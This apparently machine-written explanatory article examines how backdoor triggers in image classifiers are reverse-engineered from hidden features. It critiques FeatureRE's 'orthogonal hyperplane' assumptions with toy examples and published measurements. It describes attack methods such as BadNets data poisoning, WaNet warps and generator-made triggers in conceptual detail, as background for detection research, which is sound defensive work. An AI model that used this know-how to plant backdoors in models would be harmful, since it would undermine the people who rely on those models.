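# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers from subspaces of a network's hidden features

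## What is a backdoor trigger, and why search for it in hidden features?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, scores each label in a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network and that appears only when an image carries a particular change, called the trigger. The network then predicts a label the attacker chose, called the target label, whatever the image shows. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a certain symbol appears in the picture. Many papers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

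Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a trained network that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor trigger typically works on many images because the network has learned it, whereas an adversarial change usually works only on the image it was made for, though some carry over to others. A strong reaction to a small patch can come from a backdoor, an adversarial weakness or bad training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors.

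### How an attacker plants one

The best-known backdoor attack is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some of the training images (say, a 3 × 3 pixel white square in the lower right corner) and changes their labels to the target label. A network trained on this data learns the ordinary classes and also learns to predict the target label when the white square is present. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) set it at 10% in their experiments for *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*.

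Data poisoning requires access only to the training data. An attacker can instead tamper with the model itself, either by running the whole training process or, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *BAN*, by altering the weights directly. The victim then downloads the finished network. Tampering with the model gives the attacker more freedom, since whoever controls training can add steps solely to make the backdoor harder to find.

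Two percentages describe how well an attack works. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean images that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target label. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) gives typical figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network without a backdoor had a BA of 94.88%. A network with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image had a BA of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. A buyer who tested the second network only on clean photographs would have no reason to suspect it.

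### What the defender has to work with

These defences assume the setting described in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the method FeatureRE. The defender has the trained model and can read all its weights and internal values. The defender also has about ten correctly labelled clean images per class, which for CIFAR-10 is about 100 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. The defender has no access to the training data, has no example of a triggered image, and does not know whether a backdoor exists or which label it would target.

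That excludes several common defences. A defender without the training set cannot clean it, and filters that watch for suspicious inputs have nothing to detect until an attacker uses the trigger. The defender can still try trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from the model alone by searching for a change to clean images that sends them all to one label. It takes a lot of computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger.

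Neural Cleanse, from 2019, set the pattern for most later work on inversion. It describes a triggered image by the formula

x̃ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image and x̃ the triggered one. The pattern t is an array of colour values of the same size as the image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays; where m is 1, the pattern replaces it; values in between mix the two. (FeatureRE's authors describe this mask as binary, but Wang, Yao and colleagues let it vary continuously so that gradient descent can adjust it.)

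For a suspected target label y_t, the search looks for the m and t that minimise

L(M(x̃), y_t) + λ|m|

over the clean images. M is the model, and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model confidently predicts y_t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask's entries, in effect the area of the trigger, and λ sets how heavily area counts.

Without that penalty the result would mean little, because some mask and pattern exist for every label, even in a clean classifier. For example, pasting a picture of a dog over any photograph makes the classifier label it "dog". A backdoored label differs in needing only a small mask. Neural Cleanse therefore repeats the search for every label and flags a label whose mask is abnormally small compared with the others. In one of its tests, on German traffic signs, the attacker's trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels. The search returned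 a pattern in the same corner whose mask summed to 14.71, close to the true 16.

### Triggers that are not patches

This formula fits BadNets exactly, and in theory Blend too. A Blend attacker mixes a fixed pattern into the image at low opacity, which is equivalent to using a mask with small values instead of ones. The SIG attack, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), also adds a fixed pattern to every image, in this case faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. SIG changes column j of an image w columns wide by Δ sin(2πjf/w), where Δ is the strength and f is the number of waves across the image.

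Other attacks alter the whole image. The filter attack applies an Instagram-style colour filter; *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) tests the Kelvin, Moon and 1977 filters. WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image slightly. The attacker randomly generates one smooth field of small displacements and uses it for every image. BppAttack reduces the image's colour depth. The attacker rounds each colour value to a coarser scale, by default 5 bits per channel, and then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels (dithering) to prevent visible bands.

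In another group of attacks, a second neural network makes a new trigger for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020) describe the input-aware attack (IAD) in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*. They train a generator together with the classifier, and train the classifier to ignore triggers generated for other images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the correct label for 88.16% of images that carried a trigger made for another image. In the sample-specific attack of Li and colleagues (ISSBA), an encoder hides a short string of text in the image as invisible noise, which differs from image to image.

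Two more terms in the literature, "clean-label" and "label-consistent", concern the labels of the altered images rather than the trigger's appearance. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person checking the training set finds no mislabelled images. SIG works this way. Because the network can learn the class without the added signal, Barni and colleagues had to alter many images to make it rely on that signal. On handwritten digits, where they used a faint left-to-right ramp in brightness instead of stripes, the attack weakened quickly once they altered fewer than a fifth of the target class. *UltraClean* (2023) describes a different remedy, the label-consistent attack, in which the attacker first makes the images hard to classify so that the network relies more on the trigger.

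Most backdoor attacks are all-to-one, meaning that the network assigns every triggered image to a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's true label. It is usually the next label in the list, so the network classifies triggered images of class 3 as class 4, and those of class 4 as class 5.

### Why a mask and a pattern are not enough

A warp applies the same displacement field to every image, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image, so the formula cannot describe it. Suppose a warp samples every pixel half a step to the left, so that each new value is the average of the pixel's old value and its left-hand neighbour's. If a pixel has brightness 200 in two photographs, and its left-hand neighbour has brightness 100 in one and 240 in the other, the warp produces 150 in the first and 220 in the second. The formula gives (1 − m) · 200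 + m · t for both photographs, because the new value depends only on the pixel's own old value, so no choice of m and t can produce both results.

Colour filters fail for other reasons. A sepia tone computes each new colour value from red, green and blue together, so the formula can't represent it, because it handles the three channels separately. A milder filter that fades the picture by replacing each value v with 0.8v + 20 does fit the formula, with m = 0.2 and t = 100 everywhere. But on an image of 32 × 32 pixels that mask sums to about 205, against 16 for the white square on the traffic signs. The penalty on area drives the search away from it, and even if the search found it, the label might no longer stand out from the rest. Reese and colleagues single out these filters because many inversion methods look for a compact patch.

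Neural Cleanse can still catch such a backdoor, because it doesn't have to reproduce the attacker's trigger. It can find any small pattern that sets off the backdoor. When Nguyen and Tran used ordinary training on warped images, Neural Cleanse caught the networks because they had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. When Nguyen and Tran added correctly labelled images with other, random warps to the training data, only the chosen warp set off the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse no longer detected it. The evasion therefore depended on control over training as well as the shape of the trigger.

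A defender could write a separate formula for each type of trigger, such as warps or filters, but would have to guess the attacker's method in advance. IAD and ISSBA generate their triggers with a neural network, so it is hard to see what formula would describe them.

### From pixels to features

FeatureRE and its successors look further inside the model. A classifier works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, or activations. One can cut the model at any layer into an extractor A, which runs from the image up to the cut, and a head B, which runs from the cut to the label scores:

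M(x) = B(A(x))

The activations at the cut, a = A(x), written in one long row, are the feature vector of the image x, and each number in it is a feature. By default, Wang and colleagues cut at the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network, where the features have more to do with what is in the picture than with single pixels. Many papers call warps and filters "feature-space triggers", meaning that the change they make has no fixed description in pixels. The attacker still changes only the image.

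Searching in hidden features may help because triggers that look different as pixels can still have a similar effect on the features. Wang, Yao and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this in two face-recognition models whose triggers covered 7% of the image. Their search returned patterns that looked nothing like the original triggers, were several times smaller and sat elsewhere in the image, but still activated the same backdoor. They then examined the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most to the trigger. In one of the two models, the average activation of these neurons was 2.14 on clean images, 17.11 with the attacker's trigger and 8.10 with the reconstructed one. Across their test models, the attack still worked when they set all the other neurons in that layer to zero.

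That is suggestive, but the triggers were a square and a watermark, fixed in place and identical in every image. FeatureRE extends the idea with an argument about what a backdoor has to do. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger overrides the content of the picture, whether it shows a ship or a frog. The head B receives only features, so something in them must indicate that the trigger is present, and it should not depend on what the picture shows. If so, some of the features should take much the same values in every triggered image, even when the trigger is a warp that changes each picture differently.

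The argument is plausible but not conclusive. A network could in principle recognise different versions of a trigger by different features, and Li and colleagues suspected something close to this when they designed ISSBA. They thought a few independent neurons are enough to encode a simple, fixed trigger, but may not be enough for one that changes with every image. FeatureRE instead assumes that the different versions cause a common change in the features. If so, a defender can search for that change without a formula for how the attacker altered the pixels.

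## What shape is the backdoor assumed to take among the features?

An all-to-one trigger overrides whatever the picture shows. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that the features carrying the trigger must act on the prediction independently of the rest. In their words, "changing Trojan and benign features will not affect each other". One group of features would then take particular values in every triggered image, while the other features would vary with the picture.

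### The backdoor subspace

FeatureRE expresses this with a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but over features instead of pixels. The feature mask m has one entry per feature, 1 if the feature belongs to the backdoor and 0 if it does not. The feature pattern t holds the values that the backdoor's features take when the trigger is present. The backdoor subspace is the set of all feature vectors that match the pattern wherever the mask is 1:

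H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

For a feature with a mask entry of 1, the condition says that its value equals the pattern's value. For a feature with a mask entry of 0, the condition reads 0 = 0, so the feature can take any value. To move an image's feature vector a into H, one overwrites the masked entries and leaves the others alone:

a′ = (1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t

If the head B predicts the target label for a′ no matter which clean image produced a, then m and t describe something that behaves like a backdoor. But an attacker can change the features only by changing the image, and H contains many vectors that no image would produce.

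The definition works cleanly only if every mask entry is 0 or 1. In the code published with the paper, RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), every entry lies strictly between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust it. Under the literal definition, even an entry of 0.001 forces its feature to equal the pattern's value, so H shrinks to the single point t. The geometry makes sense only if one treats small entries as zero.

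### Why "hyperplane" is a loose name

Wang and colleagues call H the "Trojan hyperplane", but it is a hyperplane only when the mask selects a single feature. A hyperplane is defined by one linear equation and has one dimension fewer than the space containing it. H is defined by one equation for each masked feature, so if the mask selects k of n features, H has n − k dimensions. In a room, for example, fixing one coordinate leaves a plane, fixing two leaves a line, and fixing all three leaves a point. The general name for such a set is an affine subspace, a flat set that need not pass through the origin.

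In practice k is much larger than 1. For 32 × 32 pixel images, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, produces 512 channels, each a 4 × 4 grid of values, for a total of 8,192 features. FeatureRE by default limits the mask to 5% of them, or about 410. With a mask of that size, H has about 7,782 dimensions, compared with 8,191 for a hyperplane. Each extra equation also adds an assumption about the network, because FeatureRE's H can require triggered images to agree on hundreds of numbers, instead of the one that a hyperplane requires.

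Some later papers use "hyperplane" to mean a boundary. Xu and colleagues, summarising FeatureRE, write that hyperplanes can separate the features of triggered images from those of clean ones. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a true hyperplane, Wx − b = 0, with backdoor behaviour on one side and clean behaviour on the other. Lying on one side of a boundary is a much weaker condition than lying in H. Suppose a feature is 0 in every clean image and 4, 7 and 11 in three triggered ones. The hyperplane where that feature equals 3 separates the two groups, even though the feature has a different value in each triggered image.

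### A classifier with four features

A toy case makes the geometry easier to check. Suppose the extractor A produces only four features, and the head B has two labels:

score(cat) = 2a₁

score(target) = a₂ + 2a₄

Here a₁ responds to cats and lies between 0 and 3. The feature a₂ responds to ordinary objects of the target class and is never negative. The head does not use a₃. The last feature, a₄, is 0 in clean images and 5 in triggered ones.

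A clear photograph of a cat has the features (3, 0, 0, 0) and scores 6 for "cat" and 0 for "target". Adding the trigger sets a₄ to 5. "Target" then scores at least 10 and "cat" at most 6, so the head predicts "target" whatever the other three features are. The mask is (0, 0, 0, 1), the pattern is (0, 0, 0, 5), and H is the set where a₄ = 5. H is a hyperplane here because one feature is fixed and three are free.

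The example depends on a₁ having an upper limit. If a₁ could reach 6, the cat would score 12 and win. The same holds in a real ResNet-18, where the head averages each channel over its 16 positions and then applies a single linear layer. Each score is therefore a sum of contributions from the features, so the backdoor's features can outweigh the others but can't switch them off. Because the other features still change the scores, independence has to be a claim about the predicted label, and it can hold only over the range of values that those features take on real images. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that this range is limited. The features in RUSSS's ResNet-18 have passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero but sets no upper limit.

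In the toy case, setting a₂ to 7 also defines a subspace on which the head predicts "target" whatever a₁ and a₃ are, just as it does on H. But a₂ is the ordinary feature of the target class and would be there in a clean model too. Finding a subspace on which the network always predicts one label is therefore not enough to show a backdoor. This is one reason FeatureRE also requires that a modest change to real images produce those features.

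### What "orthogonal" means here

Wang and colleagues describe the backdoor's activation values as "orthogonal" to the others. In geometry, two vectors are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, meaning their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. Orthogonality does not imply independence of effect, or vice versa.

In the toy case, the clean cat has the features (3, 0, 0, 0) and the same cat with the trigger has (3, 0, 0, 5). Their inner product is 9 and the angle between them is about 59°, so they are not orthogonal, even though the backdoor overrides every picture. A weaker trigger that sets a₄ to 2 changes the features by (0, 0, 0, 2), which is exactly orthogonal to the clean cat's features. But the target then scores only 4, which is lower than a clear cat's score of 6 and higher than a faint cat's score of 2, so the outcome depends on the picture's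 content.

Changes to the masked features are at right angles to changes in the unmasked ones for any mask in any network, because the two sets of features are different coordinates. If "orthogonal" means only this, it doesn't distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one.

The argument clearly depends on independence, and the paper's own stress test supports that reading. To break the orthogonality, Wang and colleagues combine the trigger's feature pattern with the features of two different clean images, and train a network with an extra penalty if the head's outputs for the two combinations are similar. Because they compare the head's outputs, they are testing whether the rest of the image affects the output when the trigger's features are present.

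RUSSS's code does use the geometric sense, however. The code includes a penalty, missing from the paper's formula, on the cosine similarity between the average features of the reconstructed triggered images and those of clean images from the target class. Cosine similarity is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1, so it is zero at a right angle. The penalty is probably meant to stop the search from finding the equivalent of a₂ = 7. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) build their method around this kind of penalty in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. Zhang and colleagues instead measure orthogonality by the angle between two gradients, the directions in which the backdoor task and the clean task each push the network's weights, and they count about 70° as orthogonal. Their result concerns how the network learns the backdoor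 and does not by itself show where the backdoor lies among the features.

### Four assumptions

FeatureRE describes the backdoor as an orthogonal hyperplane, which combines four assumptions: the backdoor occupies few features (compactness), these features take nearly the same values in every triggered image (constancy), they determine the prediction regardless of the other features (independence), and they are individual features rather than mixtures (axis alignment). A network can satisfy some of these assumptions and not others.

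FeatureRE limits its mask to 5% of the features, which assumes that the backdoor is compact. Suppose instead that a backdoor needs to add 10 points to the target's score and spreads that increase evenly over all 8,192 features. Any 410 of them would add only half a point in total, so no 5% mask could reproduce the attack. FeatureRE's argument doesn't rule this out, since a trigger can override every picture by changing few features or many. Wang and colleagues take the limit on mask size from earlier methods that search among pixels, where it made sense because people notice a large patch. Nobody looks at the features, so the attacker doesn't have that reason to keep the backdoor small.

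The defender still needs the limit on the mask's size. With a mask of all ones, the defender could copy in the complete feature vector of any photograph from the target class, and the head would predict the target label every time, even in a clean model. This is like pasting a picture of a dog over the whole input image when the target class is "dog".

**Constancy.** In the toy case, any value of a₄ above 3 guarantees the target label. An attack that produced 4, 7 and 11 in different images would work every time, but the right description of it would be the region a₄ > 3, which has no single pattern t. Wang and colleagues allow some variation, asking by default that the standard deviation of the backdoor's features across triggered images stay below 0.25. That limit has no fixed meaning across networks, because doubling a₄ and halving its weight in the head doubles the standard deviation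 without changing any prediction. They also note that rescaling weights can leave the output the same, which makes it hard to set limits on particular activation values.

This variation may do little harm, because the average of 4, 7 and 11 still sets off the backdoor. It would be worse if different versions of the trigger used different features altogether. The triggered images would then fall into several groups, each with its own mask and pattern, and a single H would cover only one group.

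A backdoor that works on every image is not necessarily independent of the other features. Suppose a trigger sets a₄ to 2 and removes the evidence of the cat by setting a₁ to 0. Every triggered cat then scores 4 for "target" and 0 for "cat", so the attack never fails. But if we take the features of a clean cat and change only a₄ to 2, "target" scores 4 and "cat" scores 6, so the backdoor seems to have vanished. The trigger's success on every image is evidence only about the combinations of features that triggered images produce, and here those never include a₄ = 2 with a₁ = 3.

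A mask could still describe this backdoor by including a₁ with the value 0. But a₁ is the ordinary cat feature, and in a network with many classes the mask might have to include the ordinary features of every class, in which case it would no longer be compact.

RUSSS's code tests independence directly. During the search, it combines the masked features of the altered images with the remaining features of randomly chosen clean images, looking for a combination that the head assigns to the target label. An all-to-all attack generally cannot pass this test, because its target depends on the true class, which the network must infer from the rest of the picture.

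A mask can only keep or drop whole features, so using one means assuming that the backdoor is axis-aligned, i.e. that it lies along the coordinates in which the network happens to store its activations. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation.

### When the backdoor acts through a sum

Change the toy head so that the backdoor works through two features together:

score(target) = a₂ + 2(a₃ + a₄)

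Suppose the trigger always makes a₃ + a₄ equal to 5 but divides the total differently from image to image. Three triggered images might have (a₃, a₄) values of (5, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 4). In each case the backdoor adds 10 points to the target's score, so the attack works as before.

The triggered images now lie in the set where a₃ + a₄ = 5. One equation defines this set, so it is a hyperplane, but it is tilted relative to the axes and no mask can express it. Masking a₄ alone fails because the images have different values of a₄ (0, 2 and 4). Masking both features with the average pattern (3, 2) gives a two-dimensional set that contains the second image but not the other two, whereas the true set has three dimensions.

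A search with a mask might still detect this backdoor, because overwriting a₃ and a₄ with 3 and 2 in the features of any clean image gives the target its 10 points. But a search that enforces constancy strictly may reject that answer, since each feature has a standard deviation of about 1.6 across the three images, even though their sum is constant. Removing the backdoor is riskier, because a defender who concluded that it sat in a₄ and set a₄ to zero would not affect the image with the values (5, 0).

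Changing coordinates would solve the problem. If we describe the same features by their sum s = a₃ + a₄ and their difference d = a₃ − a₄, the backdoor is s = 5, and a mask that selects s captures it exactly. The general form of such a set is {a : Va = c}, where each row of the matrix V is a direction among the features and c holds the required values. FeatureRE's H is the special case in which every row of V selects one feature. Xu and colleagues list this as a weakness to work on, noting that a fixed mask does not always align with the benign and backdoor features. UNICORN applies its mask after a learned transformation.

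The sum is a realistic example. ResNet-18's head averages each channel over its 16 positions, so any two features in the same channel affect the output identically, as a₃ and a₄ do here. If a trigger's trace appeared at different positions in different images, the individual features would vary while the channel's average stayed the same. For that architecture, the 512 channel averages would be more natural coordinates for a backdoor than the 8,192 separate features.

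Wang and colleagues expect the simpler shape because a layer without the orthogonality would mix benign and backdoor features, and the network would then lose either benign accuracy or attack success. They conclude that a successful attack should show the orthogonality by the last convolutional layer. This argument does not prove all four assumptions. In the tilted example, the attack succeeds on every image and clean images keep their correct labels, although the backdoor is not aligned with any single feature.

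They also reason that once the orthogonality appears in one layer, it persists in all later ones, citing earlier findings that deeper layers separate concepts better. The network's prediction does persist, but the alignment need not. Go back to the first toy head, where triggered images have a₄ = 5, and suppose that one more layer replaces a₁ and a₄ with

u = a₄ + a₁

v = a₄ + 3 − a₁

In triggered images, u and v each range from 5 to 8 depending on the cat, and only their sum is fixed, at 13. A linear head can recover exactly the same scores from them, since 2a₁ = u − v + 3 and 2a₄ = u + v − 3. The extra layer therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, but a mask can no longer isolate the backdoor. Training may well favour the aligned version, but confirming that would require measurements on trained networks.

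## Do backdoored networks really have that shape?

Before building their search, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 with six attacks (BadNets, a clean-label attack, an Instagram filter, WaNet, SIG and IAD) and plotted the last convolutional layer's features in three dimensions. Most triggered images sit at about the same height and form a flat sheet, whereas the clean images do not. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the Trojan hyperplane, but how strongly the plots support that conclusion depends on what the three axes measure.

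### What the axes of the plot measure

The two horizontal axes come from principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data that vary in many directions. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Wang and colleagues applied it to clean training images and used two of the resulting directions, so an image's horizontal position reflects its ordinary content.

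The vertical axis represents the backdoor. Wang and colleagues fed real triggered images to each network, ranked the features by their importance to the backdoor, and kept the top 3%, which is about 246 of the 8,192 features. An image's height is the length of the vector formed by its values on those features:

z = ‖m ⊙ A(x)‖

They ranked the features with SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 for dividing the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a team's winnings among the players. The calculation starts with every feature at a neutral value, such as its average over some reference images, then switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's effect can depend on which others are already switched on, so its credit is the average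 over all possible orders. For example, if a backdoor adds 10 points to the target's score only when two features are both active, whichever is switched on second gets all 10 points. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 5.

SHAP usually has to estimate this average when there are thousands of features. But ResNet-18's head is linear, so a feature's credit for the target's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its actual and neutral values.

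The features that rank highest are therefore those that the trigger changes a lot and that the head weights heavily. Wang and colleagues chose features that tend to differ between triggered and clean images, so the gap in height between the two groups partly results from that choice. The similar heights among the triggered images are more informative. WaNet and IAD change the pixels differently in every image, so their triggered images could have ended up at different heights.

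Even so, equal heights in the plot do not show that the masked features are constant. With two masked features, the vectors (5, 0), (3, 4) and (0, 5) all have length 5, but their feature values differ. Vectors of a given length form a sphere, which looks flat in the plot because the vertical axis shows length. Measuring how much each feature varies across triggered images would test constancy directly.

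The plot is even weaker evidence for compactness, because Wang and colleagues chose the 3% figure, and a backdoor spread over every feature would also have a top 3%. Testing whether the other 97% also carry the backdoor requires an intervention, such as resetting the top 3% to their clean values and checking whether the trigger still works. The earlier Neural Cleanse experiment was an intervention of this kind. The researchers silenced most of a layer and the attack survived, but the triggers were fixed patches.

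Computing the values on the vertical axis also requires triggered images, which a defender does not have. The plot supports the claim that, for each of the six triggers, some group of individual features responds strongly and with similar overall strength. The plot gives no evidence that a search using only clean images would find that group.

### Does the separation grow with depth?

If later layers separate the backdoor from ordinary features more cleanly, FeatureRE should work better when it cuts the network at a later layer. Wang and colleagues tried five cuts against the BadNets, filter, WaNet and IAD attacks. They measured detection accuracy, the share of all models, clean and backdoored, that the method classifies correctly. Average accuracy rose from 86.5% at the 9th convolutional layer to 87.75% at the 11th, 89.5% at the 13th, 94% at the 15th and 94.75% at the last. For IAD, accuracy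 was 85% at the first three cuts, then rose to 90% and 95%.

The main experiment used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack. If the layer test used the same number, each model accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the gain is about three models in 40. This is a small gain, but it appears in all four attacks.

Better separation is one possible explanation. Another is that the search may be easier with a simpler head, whatever shape the backdoor has. After the last cut, the head consists of an averaging step and one linear layer, whereas after the 9th layer it still contains eight convolutional layers. Detection accuracy also depends on false alarms, so it can rise because there are fewer of them, even if the search is no better at finding backdoors.

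An experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids both problems. Their detector searches for an input that the model assigns to a label by the widest possible margin, with a penalty if the input's features resemble those of ordinary images of that class. Since the search always runs through the whole network, moving the cut changes only where the detector compares features. They tested it on a BadNets trigger that sends images from one class to one other class. The detector found the backdoor and its target in 74% of trials when it compared features at the 9th layer, and in 96% when it compared them at the last layer. The share of clean models it correctly cleared also rose, from 88% to 96%.

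This is better evidence that later layers distinguish the backdoor from the target class's ordinary features. It does not show that the separation is complete at the end of the network, or that FeatureRE requires complete separation. Accuracy at the 9th layer is already 86.5%, far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Must a successful attack separate the features?

Wang and colleagues claim that a successful attack must show the orthogonality. They base this on a stress test in which they penalised a BadNets network for keeping the trigger's effect independent. Benign accuracy fell from 94.34% to 87.36% and attack success from 99.98% to 93.67%, which they interpret as confirmation. FeatureRE's detection accuracy also fell, from 98% to 65%.

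The result shows that avoiding this shape has a drawback, but hardly that backdoors need it. The attack success rate of 93.67% is higher than the 92.44% of Wang and colleagues' own IAD models on CIFAR-10, which they count as successfully attacked. The seven-point loss in benign accuracy is more serious, since a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice it. But they tried only one penalty, on one trigger and one architecture, and a better-tuned penalty might reduce accuracy less. There is also some doubt about what they penalised, because the published formula applies the mask the opposite way round from the formula used in the search, though this is probably a misprint.

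Their remarks on the clean-label attack also fit poorly with the claim. FeatureRE did somewhat worse on this attack, and they suspect that its backdoor and ordinary features are "highly mixed". The networks backdoored this way still had a benign accuracy of 93.51% and an attack success rate of 86.94%. If they are right, an attack can usually work even when the features are mixed. Attacks designed to reduce the separation, discussed later, are a harder test of the claim.

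### How closely triggered images resemble the target class

A backdoor can raise the target class's score by using features of its own, like a₄ in the four-feature classifier, or by activating the class's ordinary features, like a₂. In the second case, the trigger makes a cat image produce the features the head normally uses to identify the target class, and there may be no separate backdoor features to find.

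Yang and colleagues measured which of these happens in networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used clean images to learn a mask for the target class, which selects features that the head can recognise the class from on their own and can't recognise it without. They then computed the average cosine similarity between the masked features of triggered images from other classes and those of clean images of the target class. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of features point in the same direction.

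The table gives this overlap at four layers. For comparison, the last two columns give the overlap at the final convolutional layer for images from other classes without a trigger, and for clean target-class images with one another. The "chessboard" trigger adds a faint chequered pattern to the whole image, and the "one pixel" trigger brightens a single pixel.

| Attack | 5th layer | 9th layer | 13th layer | 17th (last) | Last layer, no trigger | Last layer, target class with itself |
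|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Chessboard | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| One pixel | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Blend | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| IAD | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
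| BppAttack | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

For the first six attacks, triggered images resemble the target class no more than the same kinds of image do without a trigger. The network changes its prediction even though the features it uses to recognise the target class barely move towards that class. We would expect this if the backdoor had its own features.

IAD and BppAttack triggers, by contrast, more than double the overlap, from 0.24 to 0.58 and from 0.26 to 0.63 respectively, so these backdoors seem to work at least partly through the target class's ordinary features. FeatureRE can still work on such backdoors, and it reached 95% accuracy on its own set of IAD models. Its mask can include ordinary features, and overwriting them can still override the rest of the image. But the overlap weakens the idea that backdoor and benign features form two separate groups.

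Yang and colleagues conclude that, apart from these two attacks, overlap is generally lower in deeper layers. The raw overlap doesn't fall steadily, however. It rises until the 13th layer for WaNet and rises again at the last layer for BadNets. This is partly because clean images of the target class also resemble one another more in some layers than in others. Dividing the overlap by that similarity gives a clearer trend. WaNet's triggered images are about 95% as similar to target-class images as those images are to each other at the 13th layer, but only 54% at the last. For each of the other six attacks, this ratio is lowest at the last layer, where it lies between 29% and 58%, compared with 78% for IAD and 86% for BppAttack.

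The attacks are harder to compare because WaNet, IAD and BppAttack ran on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, while the others ran on the standard version. This might explain why those three have the highest overlaps in the middle layers, but it can't fully explain the last layer, where WaNet's overlap is similar to the rest. Yang and colleagues also kept poisoning rates close to the minimum needed for a working attack (0.1% for BadNets, for example), and more heavily poisoned networks may look different.

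The label-consistent attack has one of the lowest overlaps in the last layer, which counts against Wang and colleagues' suspicion about clean-label attacks. But the two groups used different versions of the attack, and features could be mixed in ways this measure misses. Low overlap with the target class supports independence only indirectly, because overlap measures similarity rather than effect. Low overlap also has no bearing on the other three assumptions, since a backdoor could be spread over thousands of features, or lie along a mixture of them, and still overlap little with the target class.

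### Why clean training leaves the backdoor in place

Zhang and colleagues try to explain the separation by how networks learn. They noticed that a network learns a backdoor much faster than it learns its ordinary task. After 10 passes through the training data, a BadNets network had an attack success rate of 100% but a benign accuracy of only 71%, which rose to 94% after 100 passes. They therefore treat training as two tasks in sequence, first the backdoor and then the ordinary task. As a check, they trained a network on poisoned data for 10 passes and then on clean data alone for 100, and the attack success rate was still 100%.

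Let θ_b be the network's weights after it has learned the backdoor and θ_c the weights after it has learned the clean task. For a triggered image x_b, a linear approximation to the change in the network's output f gives

f(x_b, θ_c) ≈ f(x_b, θ_b) + ∇f(x_b, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the gradient is at right angles to the change in weights, the last term is zero and clean training leaves the response to the trigger unchanged. For the case where they are only nearly at right angles, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the backdoor's error. This bound grows with the inner products between the gradients for clean and triggered images.

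The linear approximation suits very wide networks whose weights move little during training. Zhang and colleagues assume the right angle and support it with measurements on ResNet-18. At the end of training, the angle between the average gradients was 61° to 79° for 12 of 13 attacks. It was 43° for the remaining attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, and 42° for a clean network. Only seven attacks reached the 70° that they treat as orthogonal. The Instagram filter (62°) and WaNet (65°), two of the triggers that motivated FeatureRE, fell below that threshold.

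An angle of 70° also isn't very close to a right angle in this setting. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in a space that large would almost certainly be very nearly 90° apart. Attacks can also succeed at much smaller angles. The attack at 43° still worked on 94% of images, and a BadNets network with a smooth function in place of the ReLU had an angle of 47° and an attack success rate of 100%.

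Orthogonal gradients may therefore help a backdoor survive training, but a backdoor does not require them. They are only indirectly connected with independence, because they concern the weights rather than the features. Zhang and colleagues report one result that suggests such a connection. When they trained triggers to work on images of only one class, so that independence could not fully hold, the angle fell to between 47° and 53°.

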